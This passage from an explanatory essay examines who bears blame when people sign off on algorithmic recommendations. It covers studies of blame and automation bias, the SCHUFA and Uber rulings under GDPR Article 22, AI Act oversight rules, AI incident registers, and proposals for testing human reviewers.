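Some of the people in earlier cases fit these descriptions. Detroit's police chief said that the face recognition software had worked as designed and blamed a detective for Porcha Woodruff's arrest. But the detective had considerable control over the lineup and the warrant request, and so deserved some of that blame. It is fair to call someone a crumple zone only when they get more blame than their control over the outcome justifies. The detective also won in court, and the judge who released Black had immunity,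 so a human decision can protect the maker even when the human isn't held liable either.

### How people assign blame

In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) tested how people judge an AI adviser. They showed 200 Americans descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. In each case, a judge followed a recommendation to grant or deny bail from an adviser, which was either an AI program or another judge. Participants rated the adviser's responsibility on a seven-point scale.

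Participants gave AI and human advisers similar ratings for causing the outcome, deserving blame and owing compensation. They thought human advisers had more authority, more of the necessary skills and a greater duty to protect the public or the defendant. Results were much the same in a second experiment, in which the AI or the human judge made the decision alone.

People therefore do not seem to excuse a bad recommendation just because it came from a machine. But participants gave both humans and AI low ratings for blame and compensation. Participants in the first experiment also did not rate the judge who followed the advice, so it cannot show whether the judge absorbed blame that belonged to the adviser, as Elish's theory predicts.

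*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. Participants placed a lot of blame on both the developers of a harmful AI system and its users. Blame for developers depended mostly on how unfair the decision seemed, and blame for users more on how much harm it did. A clearly discriminatory explanation, such as one based on race, increased blame for both groups but not for the AI. Participants evidently did not think they had to choose between blaming developers and blaming users, although the defense usually presents it as a choice.

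Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how responsible people feel for their decisions. The 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that ran into ten emergencies. In each emergency, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. A simulated AI blocked actions it classified as unsafe, so some groups could choose from all six actions and others from only four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

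People with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Faas and colleagues report in their summary that the restriction did not change how people judged the AI, but their results include a significant difference in those judgments between the one-option and six-option groups.

Participants in the one-option group were like an official who can only approve or reject a recommendation. But rejecting the last option could not save the drone, and they did so in only about 3% of decisions. By contrast, when a benefits official refuses to stop a payment, the tenant keeps the apartment. That official's position is closer to having two options, so the study suggests that officials may still feel responsible if they can really refuse. However, the study was a simulation with no real consequences, and most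 participants presumably had little experience with drones.

### Does blame keep people careful?

There are good reasons to hold the person who signs responsible. An official has more reason to read the file when expecting to answer for a mistake than when able to blame the software. If courts routinely shifted liability to the tool's maker, some reviewers might stop checking altogether. The reviewer is also often the only person who can catch an error in a particular case before it does harm.

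*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is a reason to keep human reviewers responsible, but it does not show that the tool's maker should have no responsibility. Accountability cannot help a reviewer who lacks the time or information to find the mistake. It may even cause harm if following the recommendation is the safest way to avoid blame, as when a judge fears releasing someone the tool rated as dangerous.

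Some errors are invisible to any single reviewer, however careful. Suppose a hiring tool rates 30% of older applicants "low" but only 25% of equally qualified younger ones. A manager with 20 applicants in each group would typically see six low ratings among the older people and five among the younger, too small a difference to reveal bias. Across a million applicants in each group, the same gap in rates would produce 50,000 extra low ratings for older people.

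A maker with many customers is better placed to find such a pattern and can correct it for all of them at once. Workday says more than 11,500 organizations use its software. It also says it has no access to applicants' data, which would make the pattern harder to find, but it has done some bias testing. If managers alone were answerable, the maker would have less reason to look.

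## European law and incident registers: when a score counts as the cause

The American cases mostly start with the person who signed and then consider whether anyone else shares the responsibility. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) started with the score, ruling that calculating a credit score can itself be the decision, even though a bank formally refuses the loan. Lawyers usually call the judgment the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency that produced the score.

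### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA sells businesses information about consumers, including scores for how likely a person is to repay a loan. It scores a person by assigning them to a group with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also used the human sign-off defense, saying that it only sent information to its business partners, who made the actual decisions.

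The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", which was much of what OQ wanted.

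The CJEU divided the rule into three conditions. First, there must be a decision, which the court read broadly to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision must be solely automated, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score by automated profiling. Third, the decision must significantly affect the person, and here the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, so that the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, then producing the score is an automated decision under Article 22.

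If the bank's refusal were the only decision, the loan officer's involvement might keep it outside Article 22. But no person takes part in calculating the score, so once the score counts as the decision, the officer's involvement matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score.

The court also worried about what would follow if it ruled the other way. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would have made no automated decision, and the bank could not explain it, because banks generally don't know how the score works. The court called this "a lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies could get around Article 22. In *Staub*, Justice Scalia had a similar worry that employers could escape liability by leaving the decision to an isolated official.

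### How strongly is "strongly"?

As the legal website Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU's ruling rests on the factual finding about how banks respond to low scores. The court did not hold that every credit score is a decision, and it set no percentage, so it is unclear whether Article 22 covers a score that leads to refusal in, say, 60% of cases.

The ruling also makes SCHUFA's duties depend on how its customers use its scores. The same score could be an automated decision when a bank follows it, but only information when a bank's staff examine each application. To tell which applies, SCHUFA would have to find out how often each bank lends to people with low scores, since its own calculations don't show this.

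The courts in SCHUFA and *Loomis* relied on different evidence, though their terms, "determining role" and "determinative factor," are similar. The Wisconsin court accepted the sentencing judge's explanation of a single defendant's sentence, while the CJEU relied on a pattern across many loan applications. A loan officer can't rebut that pattern by saying that other factors supported a refusal.

However, the pattern can overstate the score's influence. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with insufficient scores, but its staff would have refused 60 of them anyway because of low incomes or existing debts. Only the other 35 refusals, about 37%, depended on the score, so any one of the 95 applicants would probably have been refused without it. Article 22 could still reasonably cover all 95, because it gives people a chance to understand and challenge a score, which they need to find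 out whether it made the difference. A court awarding compensation for a lost loan would need better evidence of whether the score caused that particular refusal.

The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorized the scoring. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of a score but not its production. The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA owed OQ compensation or whether the lender had done anything wrong.

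### Uber's two reviewers

In the SCHUFA case, everyone agreed that a machine produced the score. In a Dutch case decided eight months earlier, Uber said that its employees had reviewed the software's output before it closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The software flagged suspicious behavior, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Internal rules required them to consider facts beyond the software's information.

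The Amsterdam district court accepted this description. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, the court held that a process requiring two employees to agree amounted to "meaningful human intervention".

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding because Uber had described a process without showing that it worked as described. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court saw no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team in Kraków contacted a blocked driver and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently. Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act", a phrase quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

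The fourth driver lost on this point. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible. An interview can give a reviewer information that the software lacked. It is better evidence than two approvals in a log that the reviewer was willing to overrule the software, though it does not prove it.

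The court in effect expected Uber to prove that the review was real, which was sensible because Uber, not the drivers, had the records. Loomis, by contrast, had to prove what had influenced the judge. Who has to prove reliance may matter as much as the wording of the legal test.

Under European regulators' guidelines, a real review requires intervention by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, according to Metikoš (2023) in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Uber rulings. Metikoš criticizes the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, because an algorithm can play a crucial role even when a person makes the decision. The SCHUFA ruling later closed part of that gap.

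Uber did not comply with the 2023 judgment, and that October the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over events between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which had received the drivers' original complaint, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention".

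Uber has appealed and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The 2023 case showed that a policy is weak evidence of what happened to a particular driver. But if the regulator is right that nobody reviewed these suspensions, this case will not help courts decide how thorough a review must be.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

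In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the new wording would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

Several member states objected too. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a compromise text from April, keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use. A company such as a lender could argue that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if its staff could have made the decision.

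The member states agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, according to Lexie White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the original Article 22 still applies. The April compromise mainly concerns when companies may automate a decision. Under it, courts would still have difficulty deciding when a decision is "solely" automated.

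### Which tests a signature can satisfy

Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind, including a simple checklist. The EU's AI Act covers only AI systems and applies its strictest duties to those it classes as high-risk, including many used in credit, hiring and policing.

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Under the Act's preamble, such a system has no impact on the substance of a decision, "whether human or automated", so a maker cannot claim the exemption merely because a person signs. The exemption suits, for example, a tool that polishes the wording of a finished report. A listed system that profiles people never qualifies, and a score that predicts how someone will behave usually involves profiling. When it does, its maker cannot avoid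 the high-risk rules by showing that staff often override the score.

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to help those people stay aware of automation bias. Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from a security video. The organization using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

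Porcha Woodruff's arrest in Detroit shows the limits of this rule. Two analysts and a manager approved the match that led to it, so the police could have produced more signatures than Article 14(5) requires. The word "separately" might have helped her if it required the second analyst to examine the candidates without knowing the first analyst's choice. But both analysts would still have been judging resemblance, which is not independent corroboration. EU or national law can also exempt the police from the two-person rule where it considers the rule disproportionate.

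The original 2024 version of Colorado's AI law covered systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in, a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan. To be a substantial factor, the output had to assist in making the decision and be "capable of altering" its outcome. That capability is easier to prove than actual influence, because a score that could have changed a decision may not have done so.

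| Test | What it depends on | Is a signature enough to satisfy it or avoid the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, in the Uber case | Whether a person meaningfully took part | No, the company needs evidence of real review |
| GDPR Article 22, in SCHUFA | Whether the lender draws strongly on the score | No, the lender's actual practice matters |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Whether the system materially influences outcomes | No, and profiling rules out the exemption |
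| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Whether two qualified people separately verified the match | Two signatures may look sufficient, but each person must have checked |
| Colorado's 2024 text | Whether the output could alter the outcome | No |

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. The AI Act's high-risk rules, including Articles 6 and 14, were due to apply in August 2026, but SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, anyone challenging a symbolic review in Europe will mostly have to use the GDPR. The GDPR does not cover police decisions such as VioGén's risk ratings, which fall under a separate EU directive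 with a similar rule on automated decisions.

### "Directly or indirectly"

Unlike judges, the people who keep incident registers try to find harms early enough to prevent more of them, so they can include a case before anyone has proved who was at fault.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, such as an injury or a violation of human rights. Article 3(49) of the AI Act uses the same phrase to define a "serious incident". The Act's list of harms includes death, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

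Under the Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents, harm can be indirect when it comes about through a human decision. In one example from the draft, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result and makes a wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. This still counts as an incident, even though the doctor made the diagnosis.

A system that "indirectly" leads to harm must still have contributed to it. If Judge Horne was right that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS, the score did not lead to the sentence, directly or indirectly. If Maven's recommendation was the only reason the school in Minab came before a commander as a target, the strike easily fits the OECD definition. The AI Act would not cover the strike regardless of Maven's role, because the Act excludes military systems.

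Article 73 of the AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident once they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". A maker may therefore have to report a death for which no court would hold it liable. This threshold suits a register, because a doubtful case may become convincing once similar ones are reported. It also means that a report is not an admission of fault. The duty covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

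### How two registers handled Spain and Detroit

A broad definition is useful only if the people or software applying it read the cases carefully. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 747* records the deaths of women whom VioGén had assessed, including Lobna Hemid. According to its description, the low score "reportedly led to inadequate protection". The entry lists the Spanish police and the Interior Ministry among the system's users but does not mention the officer who accepted Hemid's score.

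The entry also includes labels that software assigned automatically, using a classification scheme developed at MIT. The labels give "AI" as the main cause, describe the harm as unintentional and place the problem under a lack of capability or robustness. The scheme has a separate category for human-computer interaction, which might have suited an officer's failure to question a score. Because the scheme allows only one main cause, it cannot show that the score and the officer's acceptance of it may both have been necessary for the harm.

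The database can't support precise counts either. The entry lists 247 women killed since 2007 as harmed by the system. But it also cites a review of 98 homicides in which VioGén had rated 43 of the women at medium risk or higher, so underestimated risk cannot explain every death. The entry is dated July 2024, more than two years after Hemid died, and the database links it to an older entry on the same system. The count is therefore two by entries or at least 247 by victims, and neither number is an estimate of the deaths that better scores would have prevented.

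The OECD's monitor made the opposite mistake with Detroit. The summary of its *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* mentions three misidentifications and wrongful arrests. Yet the monitor classed the case as a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly cause harm in future, because "no direct or indirect harm has been reported". That is wrong under the OECD's own definition, since Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff had both already spent time in custody.

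The mistake may have arisen because the software classified a news story about privacy and falling search numbers instead of the arrests behind it. AI generated both the summary and the explanation, and the explanation refers to what "the article" describes. It doesn't mention the detectives, witnesses or magistrates, so the mistake does not show that the OECD accepts the human sign-off defense. The OECD also states that the monitor's content does not represent its official views. Still, a police department could quote the hazard label as though an international body had found that the technology harmed nobody.

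Both entries would be more useful with separate fields for what the system recommended, what the person did, and how strong the evidence is that the person relied on the recommendation. An editor could then record Hemid's death as an incident without choosing between the score and the officer as its cause.

### The case against relying on human oversight

The scholar Ben Green argues that lawmakers can make matters worse if they respond to unreliable sign-offs by demanding better human oversight. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, so the policies legitimize faulty tools. An agency can adopt a tool that it would otherwise have to reject, because an official will supposedly catch the errors. When the official misses one, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

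Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency was allowed to use the tool. This would shift the burden from the official who must catch each error to the agency that wants to rely on that oversight.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view in *TechDispatch #2/2025*. The paper lists a dozen mistaken assumptions about human oversight, with a real example of each. They include the assumptions that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it, and that this person has the authority to disagree, knows when to step in, and wants to protect the people affected.

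Several of the examples show how an organization can make its employees' formal power to override an algorithm useless. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups for different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated notices demanding that people repay welfare benefits. Many approved the notices without a proper review because managers set volume targets. Like the reported targets at naviHealth, these targets affected decisions without changing who had the authority to make them.

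The paper also describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. In another experiment, involving 220 clinicians, wrong treatment recommendations did more damage when they came with simple, limited explanations. Explaining a score may therefore not be enough to make reviewers skeptical.

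In a third study, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending saw recommendations either from a system designed to reduce bias or from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A human reviewer may therefore have enough time and information to correct a biased tool and still not do it.

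The paper's evidence of automation bias at a police force in Durham, England, is weaker. It reports that officers frequently followed a tool's predictions of reoffending, but as with VioGén, frequent agreement does not show how much the tool influenced decisions. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so it does not settle what Article 22 requires. It advises organizations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the decisions are automated and to build in proper oversight.

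### Testing the reviewers

Nobody has shown that human oversight must fail. Allegheny County's call screeners caught many badly wrong scores, and some of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study improved on their tool's recommendations. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that organizations can design oversight deliberately and measure whether it works. They define effective oversight as oversight that reduces how often harm occurs and how severe it is.

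They describe three increasingly demanding goals. The first is handover, where a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. The second is error detection, where the person recognizes and corrects wrong outputs. The third is synergy, where people correct wrong outputs and accept right ones so reliably that they and the system do better together than either would alone.

The difference between the last two goals matters when an organization cites the errors its staff have caught. Suppose a benefits office tests its reviewers on 1,000 past claims with known answers, and the tool's yes-or-no recommendation is wrong in 100. The reviewers correct 60 of those but also reject 90 of the 900 correct recommendations. They finish with 130 wrong decisions, 40 they missed and 90 they introduced, compared with 100 if the office had followed the tool. The reviewers might still be worth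 having if the errors they caught were much more serious than those they added, for example if they prevented wrongful evictions but introduced small overpayments. The office would have to measure both kinds of error to know.

Gaube and colleagues also recommend oversight beyond the individual case. One group might check single outputs as they appear, while another looks for patterns over weeks and can change or retrain the system. A third can enforce legal and contractual duties. This answers part of Green's objection, because no single official has to discover a small bias. The second group would need outcome data from every office that uses the tool, and the vendor's customers may be unwilling to share it.

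Gaube and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet fully understand what makes oversight effective, and that poor oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Their framework is a plan for testing reviewers, and they report no trial showing that organizations that follow it make fewer mistakes. The framework is compatible with Green's main demand, since an agency could test reviewers before adopting a tool and reject the tool if the reviewers failed. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively but sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch.
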